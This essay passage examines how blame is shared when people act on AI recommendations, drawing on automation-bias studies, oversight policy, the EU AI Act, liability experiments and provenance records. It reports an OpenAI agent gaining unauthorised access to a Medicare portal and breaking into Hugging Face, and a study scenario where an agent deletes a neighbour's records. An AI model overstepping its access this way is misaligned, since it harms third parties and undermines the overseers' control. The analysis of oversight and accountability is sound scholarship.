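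Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable monitors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

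The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their real work. This is somewhat reassuring for hospitals, although the radiologists were experts at a familiar task and still did badly.

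The pharmacists studied by Lester and colleagues did better. When the AI system wrongly approved a bottle, those who saw only its verdict still rejected it 76.7% of the time, and those who also saw how confident the system was rejected it 83.3% of the time. But each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw only two such bottles, so the groups differed by two decisions out of 30.

A hospital that knows about automation bias can't fairly blame the pharmacist alone for it, especially if a better screen would reduce it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians considered six cases, three of them with wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain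 could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The pharmacist can't use automation bias to excuse everything, either. If a real guideline that seems to support the dose misleads her, she has made a mistake that many careful people would make. But if she had four minutes to open the kidney results and never did, she didn't do the check.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years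 of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand.

Elish argues that operators, though not always innocent, may attract more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. The hospital's pharmacist could prevent about half an error a day by being perfect, while the hospital could prevent four and a half by hiring enough staff. If an inquiry into an overdose ends with a warning on her file and no change to staffing, she has served as a crumple zone. The related term "blame leakage" refers to blame that people first give to an AI system and then shift to its user or victim.

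In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often make the combined result worse. Requiring a human check can do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose it to the staff who use it. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits its purpose and that the planned oversight works, and to let the public review the evidence.

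Organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to outperform people, then put those same people in charge of catching the systems' mistakes, an irony of human oversight that Sterz and colleagues acknowledge.

Sterz and colleagues nevertheless think Green's evidence is mixed, since operators in other studies did find errors, and researchers have learned what helps them. In one method, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds, and if it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions of person and system more accurate.

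Gaube and colleagues defend oversight by dividing it among several people. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another watches the error rate over weeks and can have the system redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Much of Green's evidence concerns the first task. A person who tracks the dosing agent's errors from month to month doesn't have to resist a persuasive recommendation every four minutes. But Gaube and colleagues concede that poor oversight can make people responsible for harm they can't prevent, and that nobody may be able to oversee several interacting agents in real time.

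That concession brings them fairly close to Green. Both sides want organisations to design oversight deliberately and test whether it works. They differ mainly over what to do when the evidence is missing. Green's position is stronger there, because an untested check can lead a hospital to take risks it would otherwise avoid. The hospital could test its own check by adding known errors to the pharmacist's queue, with her agreement, and counting how many she finds. If she finds 30% rather than 80%, the committee should change the check before it considers blaming her.

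### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these demands into duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 is mainly about design. As Sterz and colleagues explain, developers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers should also help them remain aware of automation bias.

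Article 26 requires deployers such as the hospital to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and report the risk.

Together, the two articles cover competence, information and power. Neither mentions the monitor's time, though "support" could include it. A hospital might therefore claim that one trained pharmacist for 400 recommendations a day is enough to comply. The claim would be weak, because oversight that misses six errors in eight is hardly effective. The expectation about automation bias is also modest, given that 20 hours of training didn't protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial.

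These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are part of products already covered by European safety law. The earlier date would apply to the agent that screened the nurse's job application. The dosing agent would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply to it.

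### What the records must show

Before anyone can judge the pharmacist or the committee, someone has to reconstruct what happened. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that records should establish two things about every party: how much its decisions contributed to the harm, and what it knew or should have known beforehand. They define a party's contribution as

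κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions neutralised).

In the invented example, a wrong dose has a 76% chance of getting past the pharmacist. The chance would be 70% if she caught every error in the doses she checked, and 20% if the hospital paid for every dose to be checked. Her lapses therefore add 6 percentage points, and the hospital's staffing decision adds 56. These figures don't account for the fact that most wrong doses injure nobody.

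The result depends on what counts as neutralising a decision. Comparing the committee's choice with full checking gives 56 points. Comparing it with not using the agent at all would give a different figure, which depends on how many errors doctors make by themselves. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is fair. Hu and colleagues accept that κ is an ideal that can be estimated but not recorded directly in a log.

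Their second requirement sets an objective standard, under which a party counts as responsible only if a reasonably informed person in its role would have foreseen this kind of harm. An organisation therefore gains nothing by keeping poor records or skipping safety tests. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. This assumes that shares of responsibility add up to a fixed total, which Parfit's torturers example makes doubtful. Asking what each party changed and what it should have known is still useful.

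For the dosing agent, the record should show the software version, each piece of data the agent used and its date, the dose it recommended, and exactly what appeared on the doctor's and the pharmacist's screens. It should also show who opened the recommendation, when, and what they changed. An investigator could use this record to find the outdated kidney result in minutes, while a hospital that lacked one might have nothing better than the agent's own explanation.

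A log of the agent's work isn't enough to judge the people around it. It may record that the pharmacist spent 20 seconds on a dose, but not that another 60 were waiting. To trace the error to the committee, the record must also include who set the number of checks, when they last reviewed it, and which error reports they had received by then. Otherwise the pharmacist will be the easiest to blame, because her work is the best documented, even though she has the least power.

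### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Records help only if someone reads them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Most of the following dates come from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order.

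| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
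| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least another 29 to tell the agency, and these two delays should be judged separately.

Neither organisation noticed anything during the first. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the access. It is fair to ask that of the people who decided how to protect the portal, but much less fair to blame a member of the agency's security staff, who had no idea that the agent existed. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the incident might never have come to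 light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

OpenAI had more of what a monitor needs, because it held the records and could stop its own agents. It found the incident only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The size of the task doesn't excuse the first delay. No employee could have read billions of runs as they happened, but OpenAI decided how many agents to run and how closely to watch them, just as the hospital decided to have one pharmacist for 400 doses.

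The second delay is easier to judge because OpenAI's security team knew by 12 August. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and added that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also apologised to Australians and promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately in future (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

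Kwon's original reason might have justified a few days of checking, but four weeks is too long to leave a government agency unaware of a weakness in its own system. OpenAI eventually wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, at 2.42 in the morning, and staff found the message about 35 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. The pharmacist has the same duty to warn promptly, on a smaller scale. If she notices several high doses in one morning, she should warn the doctors without waiting to work out the cause.

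### When the monitor is an AI

OpenAI has since turned to AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Hospitals could do something similar for far less. Suppose a second agent checks all 400 of the day's doses and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The pharmacist would have 26 doses to examine, which would take her less than two hours. If she confirmed 80% of the real errors among them, the hospital would catch about five of the eight errors, compared with two under random sampling.

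These figures assume that the second agent's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both run on the same model, both might misread the dietitian's note in the same way, and the second would approve the dose that most needed checking. An AI monitor may also rely too heavily on its tools. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models put too much weight on a conventional scanner's assurances when they use it to look for security flaws in software. It tries remedies from research on people, such as making the model commit to a verdict before it sees the scanner's.

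There is some evidence that AI checkers help people. The traffic light in the trial with 72 physicians combined ratings from three language models from different families, but the physicians still made the decisions. The pharmacist can't fairly be blamed for the doses that the second dosing agent passes, because she never sees them, and the second agent can't fairly be blamed either if it too believes nothing.

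Whoever chose the second agent, decided how readily it should flag problems, and judged that its approval was good enough is responsible for those errors. In the hospital, that is the committee again, along with the developer if it made false claims about how well the agent works. Adding a third agent to check the second would only give the committee another decision to explain.

The committee could put the pharmacist in charge of the second agent, but this would be fair only if she could find out what it misses. After checking the doses it flags, she would have time to check about 94 more a day, which she could pick at random from the doses it had passed. She would find an error about once every three days. When she did, she would need the authority to make the second agent stricter or switch off the first.

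## What does the person who follows the recommendation answer for?

If the pharmacist misses an overdose, the doctor is the last person who can stop it. She answers for the prescription by default because she signed it. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when an AI system only suggests one. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) thought a doctor who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient then died by suicide.

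In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina argues that ordinary responsibility applies to AI advice too. The person who receives the advice is free to reject it and can usually find out more. If she lets her own judgement decay by relying on the software, she may also be to blame for that, unless someone deceived or forced her. But people rely on advice every day, and we often don't blame them when it turns out to be wrong.

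### When relying on advice is an excuse

Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. An AI system gives her an estimate, based on a photograph, of how likely the animal is to be a dog. The system has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow, so it might classify a wolf on a lawn as a dog.

She can't know about the snow, but she does know that a mistake would put a wolf in her home and that she doesn't have to adopt the animal today. A high success rate is a good enough reason to watch a film that software recommends, but not to adopt an animal that might be a wolf.

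Relying on a recommendation excuses someone if she had good reason to trust it on this kind of question, saw no sign that it was wrong, and could not reasonably have checked it or waited. What counts as reasonable depends on who she is. Canadian courts, for example, compare a doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician in similar circumstances. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) lists specialty, training, setting and resources among the factors the courts consider.

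We can compare the doctor with a junior clerk at an online shop, who refuses refunds when an agent recommends it, and with a customer who asks the shop's chatbot whether he can return a coat.

| | Doctor | Junior clerk | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can judge whether a dose suits the patient | Knows the refund rules, but not how the agent detects fraud | None that the shop could expect |
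| Access to reasons | Can open the kidney results | Sees the words "high risk" | Sees only the answer |
| Freedom to refuse | Can prescribe a different dose | Needs a manager's approval | Can ignore the answer, but has no reason to |
| What reliance excuses | Only errors she couldn't reasonably have found | Most wrong refusals, but not obvious ones | Nearly everything, unless he had reason to doubt the answer |

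Suppose the agent marks a refund request as high risk because the buyer has moved house twice. The clerk can't see the reason, so she isn't to blame for refusing the refund. If the buyer then sends the courier's written apology and a photograph of a smashed kettle, she should show them to her manager. If the manager tells her to follow the agent anyway, the manager is mainly responsible for the decision.

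The customer has the strongest excuse, as Moffatt did when he believed the airline's chatbot. The doctor normally has the weakest, but if the hospital gives her no real time or freedom to change the doses the agent recommends, her position is much closer to the clerk's.

### Whose judgement was it?

The doctor's signature makes her accountable for the dose, but the judgement behind it may not be hers. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) imagines Susan, a recruiter who has to choose one person from many applicants. When she reads the applications herself, her choice reflects what she values. She wants a diverse team and likes people who work hard, but is wary of workaholics. Then she starts using software that ranks the applicants. She understands it fairly well, but doesn't know how it weighs experience against education or how it treats an applicant's stated commitment to diversity. If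 she follows the ranking, she still makes the choice, but that choice partly reflects priorities she has never agreed to.

Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool contains value judgements that significantly influence a decision and the person using the tool hasn't endorsed them. Even if Susan shares the priorities built into the software, the gap remains because she didn't know what they were. It would also remain if the software selected an excellent candidate, because the choice still wouldn't express Susan's judgement.

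A recommended dose can contain a value judgement too. A higher dose of the antibiotic may make a cure more likely, but it also puts the patient's hearing at greater risk. If the developer rewarded the agent only for curing infections, its recommendations might give little weight to hearing loss, and the doctor who signs would then accept this trade-off without realising it.

Some software makes the trade-off even harder to find. Zeiser describes a system for breast cancer that predicts which treatment other physicians would have chosen and recommends it. This replaces a judgement about what is best for the patient with a statistic about what doctors tend to do, and the doctor using the system can't tell why they chose that treatment. Software that only supplies facts leaves more of the judgement to her, but not all. If it labels a mole "potentially cancerous", someone had to decide how suspicious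 a mole must look to get that label.

One could object that the doctor adopts these judgements by accepting the recommendation. She knew it involved some trade-off and could have asked what it was. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by its terms. Doctors also follow guidelines whose authors have already weighed the benefits and harms, and we still hold those doctors responsible for what they prescribe.

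This is right about accountability, and Zeiser agrees that someone who can't explain a decision may still deserve blame for relying carelessly on software. But people can be bound by a clause they didn't choose. A tenant who signs a lease without noticing that it bans pets has to obey the ban, but her signature is evidence of how much she was willing to sign unread, not of her opinion of pets. Similarly, the decision to rely on the agent is the doctor's own and shows how careful she is, even if the trade-off between cure and hearing isn't hers. Guidelines are different mainly because they are usually published with reasons, which a doctor can read and agree with. Zeiser accepts that we always depend somewhat on other people's judgements, and he suggests that ownership of a decision may come in degrees.

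The difference matters when the patient asks why anyone thought a better chance of a cure was worth the risk to her hearing. The doctor can explain why she trusted the agent, but if she never considered the trade-off, she can't answer the patient's question. Zeiser suggests showing users a tool's priorities so that they can endorse them, or letting users adjust them. Current methods of explaining AI output help only partly. A heat map, for instance, shows which part of a scan influenced the software, but not whether that part should have mattered. A simpler option for the dosing agent would be to display two doses with the risks of each and let the doctor and patient choose.

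### Follow the agent or overrule it

Suppose the doctor reads the record and thinks the recommended dose is too high. A lawyer will ask why she ignored her doubts if she prescribes it and it injures the patient, or why she overruled a system that was right if she prescribes less and the infection spreads. Three of the 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while two thought such tools might help them document the reasons for a decision. *Ethical and Legal Challenges* adds that once a tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor might be negligent for ignoring it.

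Some legal scholars had instead expected doctors to risk liability by following unusual advice from an AI system, because malpractice law tends to protect those who provide standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommended dose was either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis used 1,356 responses and excluded people who failed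 comprehension checks and a few others.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. These are the average ratings from both studies.

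| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave the nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

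The Americans gave physicians credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI system. If only standard care had mattered, the first and third rows would have the highest ratings. In 2020, a physician who rejected unusual advice was rated slightly lower than one who accepted it, and in the later samples there was no clear difference.

Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the American result, and the order of the ratings is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Opinions may have changed, or the difference may come from how the two studies recruited and screened people. The later study excluded almost half of its American participants.

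The researchers conclude that German physicians also took both factors into account. However, the physicians' preference for accepting advice didn't depend to a statistically significant extent on whether the dose was standard, so a simple rule of following the AI system fits their ratings about as well. With only about 60 physicians per version, the study can't show which explanation is right.

Hindsight may also have affected all these ratings. When the physician followed the advice and the patient suffered harm, the advice had been wrong for that patient. Participants who criticised the physician for rejecting the advice knew that it had been right. But real juries see much the same selection of cases, because patients who get better after a doctor overrules bad advice have no reason to sue.

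### The price of disagreeing

Research in radiology has examined how jurors judge a doctor who overlooks something an AI system has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They considered one radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a chest abnormality. Each juror was randomly assigned to one of five versions of the evidence about AI.

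In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. Nearly three-quarters did when an AI system had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, and half did when the system had missed it too. Information about errors helped the radiologist, as only a third sided with the patient when the system had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong.

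A follow-up study gave 282 people a similar case, in which the AI system flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan only once, after the system had flagged it, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after seeing the system's result. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but in the second he had first formed his own judgement.

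These figures let us estimate how a doctor would behave if she cared only about her own liability. Suppose that either her dose or the agent's is right, that either dose would do the same harm if it were wrong, and that jurors treat her like the radiologist. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong. If she follows it, her chance of losing in court is 0.5 × p. If she overrules it, her chance is 0.75 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6, so she would follow the agent whenever p is lower than that.

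She would therefore overrule the agent only if she was at least 60% sure it was wrong, although overruling it would benefit the patient whenever she was more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 60%, she has a selfish reason to sign a dose she thinks is probably wrong. If she wrote down her own dose before seeing the agent's, and jurors gave her the same credit as the radiologist who read the scan twice, the threshold would fall to about 51%. These are rough figures from mock jurors, but asking doctors to record a dose first would take little effort, and it would also give an investigator better evidence of what the doctors thought.

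Fear of a lawsuit can explain why a doctor signs a dose that she thinks is wrong, but it doesn't justify signing it. She also shouldn't assume that she knows better. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than doctors do with ordinary patients, vague unease about an ordinary patient's dose is a weak reason to overrule it. She has a very good reason to overrule it if her patient has weak kidneys and the agent often makes mistakes with such patients.

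Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests. Hospitals could reduce this incentive by treating a well-documented disagreement as part of the job, even when the radiologist turns out to be wrong.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Judges have been much less forgiving of lawyers who rely on AI. Chatbots sometimes invent court rulings with plausible names and quotations, and many lawyers have cited these rulings in filings.

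In June 2025, two senior English judges dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent rulings in a housing claim against a London council. The judges concluded that she had either invented the rulings deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. In the second, the solicitor for a man seeking about £89 million from a bank had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had trusted it. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

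The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research, just as they must check a trainee's work. They referred both lawyers to their professional regulators. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, depended on what each lawyer knew. The solicitor hadn't known the cases were false, so he didn't meet the test. The judges thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. Her inexperience counted in her favour, as the clerk's would, but it didn't remove her duty to check.

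American judges have taken a similar view. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and said he hadn't known it could make up cases. The court didn't accept this as an excuse. But it refused to make him pay his opponents' legal fees, partly because their lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations either. Two months earlier, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama had removed three lawyers from a case although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The other two had put their names to documents without checking the citations.

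This strictness is compatible with the mock jurors' sympathy for physicians who follow an AI system. A lawyer can find out for certain in a few minutes whether a case exists, but a physician can't look up whether an unusual dose of chemotherapy will save a particular patient. The doctor in the hospital case is more like the lawyers, because she could have seen from the kidney results and a standard dosing table that the antibiotic dose was too high.

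### Duties nobody can hand over

Lawyers call a duty non-delegable if a person can give the work to someone else but remains liable if they do it badly. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied this idea to a lawyer's signature on court papers. Under the rule at the time, the lawyer who signed was personally responsible, and the court could not punish his firm instead. The rule now usually makes the firm responsible as well, but the lawyer still can't avoid responsibility by blaming whoever did the research.

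The law also uses non-delegable duties to protect people who depend on an institution. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was non-delegable, so the council could be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. The girl and her parents had no say in who ran the lesson, and her protection shouldn't depend on a contract they had never seen.

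A hospital patient is in a similar position when software recommends her dose. But the rule in *Woodland* makes an institution liable for someone else's negligence, and software can't be negligent, so a court would probably ask whether the hospital or the doctor had used the software carefully.

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that some decisions are also morally non-delegable. Someone facing life in prison, or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment that could save her, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for her life. Susienka thinks that leaving such decisions to AI denies people a form of respect, even if every human expert would have reached the same result. She thinks it also diminishes the people who should have decided, because they stop exercising their own moral judgement. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least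 some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones.

Her argument is persuasive about life sentences but weaker about routine prescriptions, where most patients would rather have the right dose than a doctor who had thought deeply about it. But a drug that could make a patient lose her hearing isn't routine for her. The doctor should tell her about the risk and ask what she would prefer, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

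### When the advice is persuasive

A developer might say that the doctor was free to refuse its agent's advice, but this excuse is weaker if the agent is very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 listeners. In the first experiment, which used text chats about British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the questions and had three weeks' notice. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

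The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Across the groups, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners also barely noticed false claims, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

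Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if listeners can't filter out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems. More of the responsibility seems to fall on those people too. Someone who hands out a leaflet can fairly say that readers were free to ignore it, but this defense is weaker for a company that uses AI to persuade people and knows they can't tell its true claims from its false ones.

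The listener is less to blame for believing a falsehood she had no way to recognise. But once she knows that feeling convinced is poor evidence, she should look for confirmation outside the conversation if much depends on the answer. Persuasive advice therefore excuses a customer, who often has nowhere else to look, more than a doctor, who can check the laboratory's record. It excuses neither of them for doing something obviously wrong, such as stealing from a grandmother's bank account.

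The experiments differ from the hospital case. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, the listeners were volunteers in online surveys, and none of the questions was about medicine. A dosing agent that displays a number isn't arguing for it, though one that answered every doubt with a dozen references might have a similar effect. When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that decline wouldn't help a patient who got the wrong dose the same afternoon. If a doctor questions a recommendation, the agent should show her the kidney result and its date before it offers any arguments.

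## How is blame divided when the agent cannot carry a share?

Jurors might want to give some of the blame for the patient's partial hearing loss to the agent that recommended the dose. But nobody can sue software, so the agent's share has to go to somebody else. It could go to the hospital, the doctor or even the patient.

### Asking jurors about the software

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out how people assign such blame. They preregistered it, recording their questions and analysis plan before collecting data. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, and each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving a loss of $100,000.

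In one case, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped. In the second, a man with a kidney condition fasts on a friend's advice while following a diet plan the friend got from an AI system. In the third, an editor uploads a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI system whose maker trains it on uploads, and strangers later extract long passages. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asks an agent to speed up his website, and the agent makes room on a shared server by deleting his neighbour's business records.

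Participants first learned that legal fault means a lack of reasonable care that caused the harm and could foreseeably cause such harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that built and ran it, which the study calls the deployer. After the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules for converting fault into payments and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

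Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the cases about the manuscript and the deleted records, where the company's system had clearly helped cause the loss.

Participants blamed the software, but apparently not because they thought it had a mind. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and whether these systems can feel pain or pleasure. Both ratings were at most weakly correlated with the blame they had given (0.12 and 0.11, and either could be zero).

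Their explanations differed more in how they saw the company. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company, which hadn't been directly involved. Another gave the agent 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The first view is convenient for a company, because the company seems to have done less when its agent seems more independent.

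### Where the agent's share went

Nguyen and colleagues measure blame leakage, the shift of the AI system's blame onto the user or victim, in two ways. They illustrate both with three participants who each began the manuscript case by assigning 10% of the blame to the novelist, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system.

When the AI system could not carry a share, one participant moved its whole 15% to the company, which left the novelist with 10%, the company with 55% and the editor with 35%. Another chose 12%, 47% and 41%, in the same order, which matches scaling up the three remaining shares proportionally to total 100%. The third chose 25%, 30% and 45%, blaming the company less after learning that its software couldn't be at fault.

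The absolute measure assumes that the company should take on everything the AI system was blamed for:

absolute leakage = the AI system's original share − the company's gain.

For the participant who scaled up the shares, that is 15 − 7, or 8 percentage points. For the one who chose 25%, 30% and 45%, it is 15 + 10, or 25 points, because the company's share fell by 10.

The proportional measure counts only the blame a party receives beyond what scaling up would give it. Scaling up would have given the novelist 11.8%, the company 47.1% and the editor 41.2%. By this measure, nothing leaked in the 12-47-41 division apart from rounding, but about 17 points leaked in the 25-30-45 division, 13 of them to the novelist.

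Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This measure excludes two answers that had given the AI system all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up.

The 73% is fair only if the company should answer for everything its software does. There is a case for that, since employers have to pay an employee's whole share. But someone who scales up the other shares hasn't chosen to protect the company, so the 27% is a better estimate of how often people shifted blame to the user or the victim in particular. American courts also usually scale up the other shares when they divide the share of a defendant who can't pay.

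The 27% may be too high or too low for a real trial. The 97 answers came from 74 people, who each worked alone from a one-paragraph story, without witnesses, lawyers or other jurors. Nobody in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI system still included, so some answers may have changed only because people reconsidered them.

The exact percentages, which compensation depends on, are also less reliable than the order in which participants ranked the parties. Participants had said whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so. When they scored one party higher than another on these questions, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if they had assigned the shares at random. But when they scored two parties the same, they gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.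 Their answers were largely consistent with whom they found more at fault, but were a poor guide to how much more.

### Who seems to have caused the harm

Far more people blame the software when they don't have to divide the blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could give both a high rating. The researchers varied who chose the goal and who chose the method.

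| Who decided what | How far each caused the loss | How far each was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | User 82, AI 62 | User 87, AI 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | User 51, AI 80 | User 50, AI 74 |
| AI chose both | User 48, AI 78 | User 49, AI 73 |

People mostly blamed whoever had decided to hack, and it made little difference whether the AI system had also thought of the goal. They weren't simply blaming whoever was closest to the harm, since the AI system did the hacking in all three versions.

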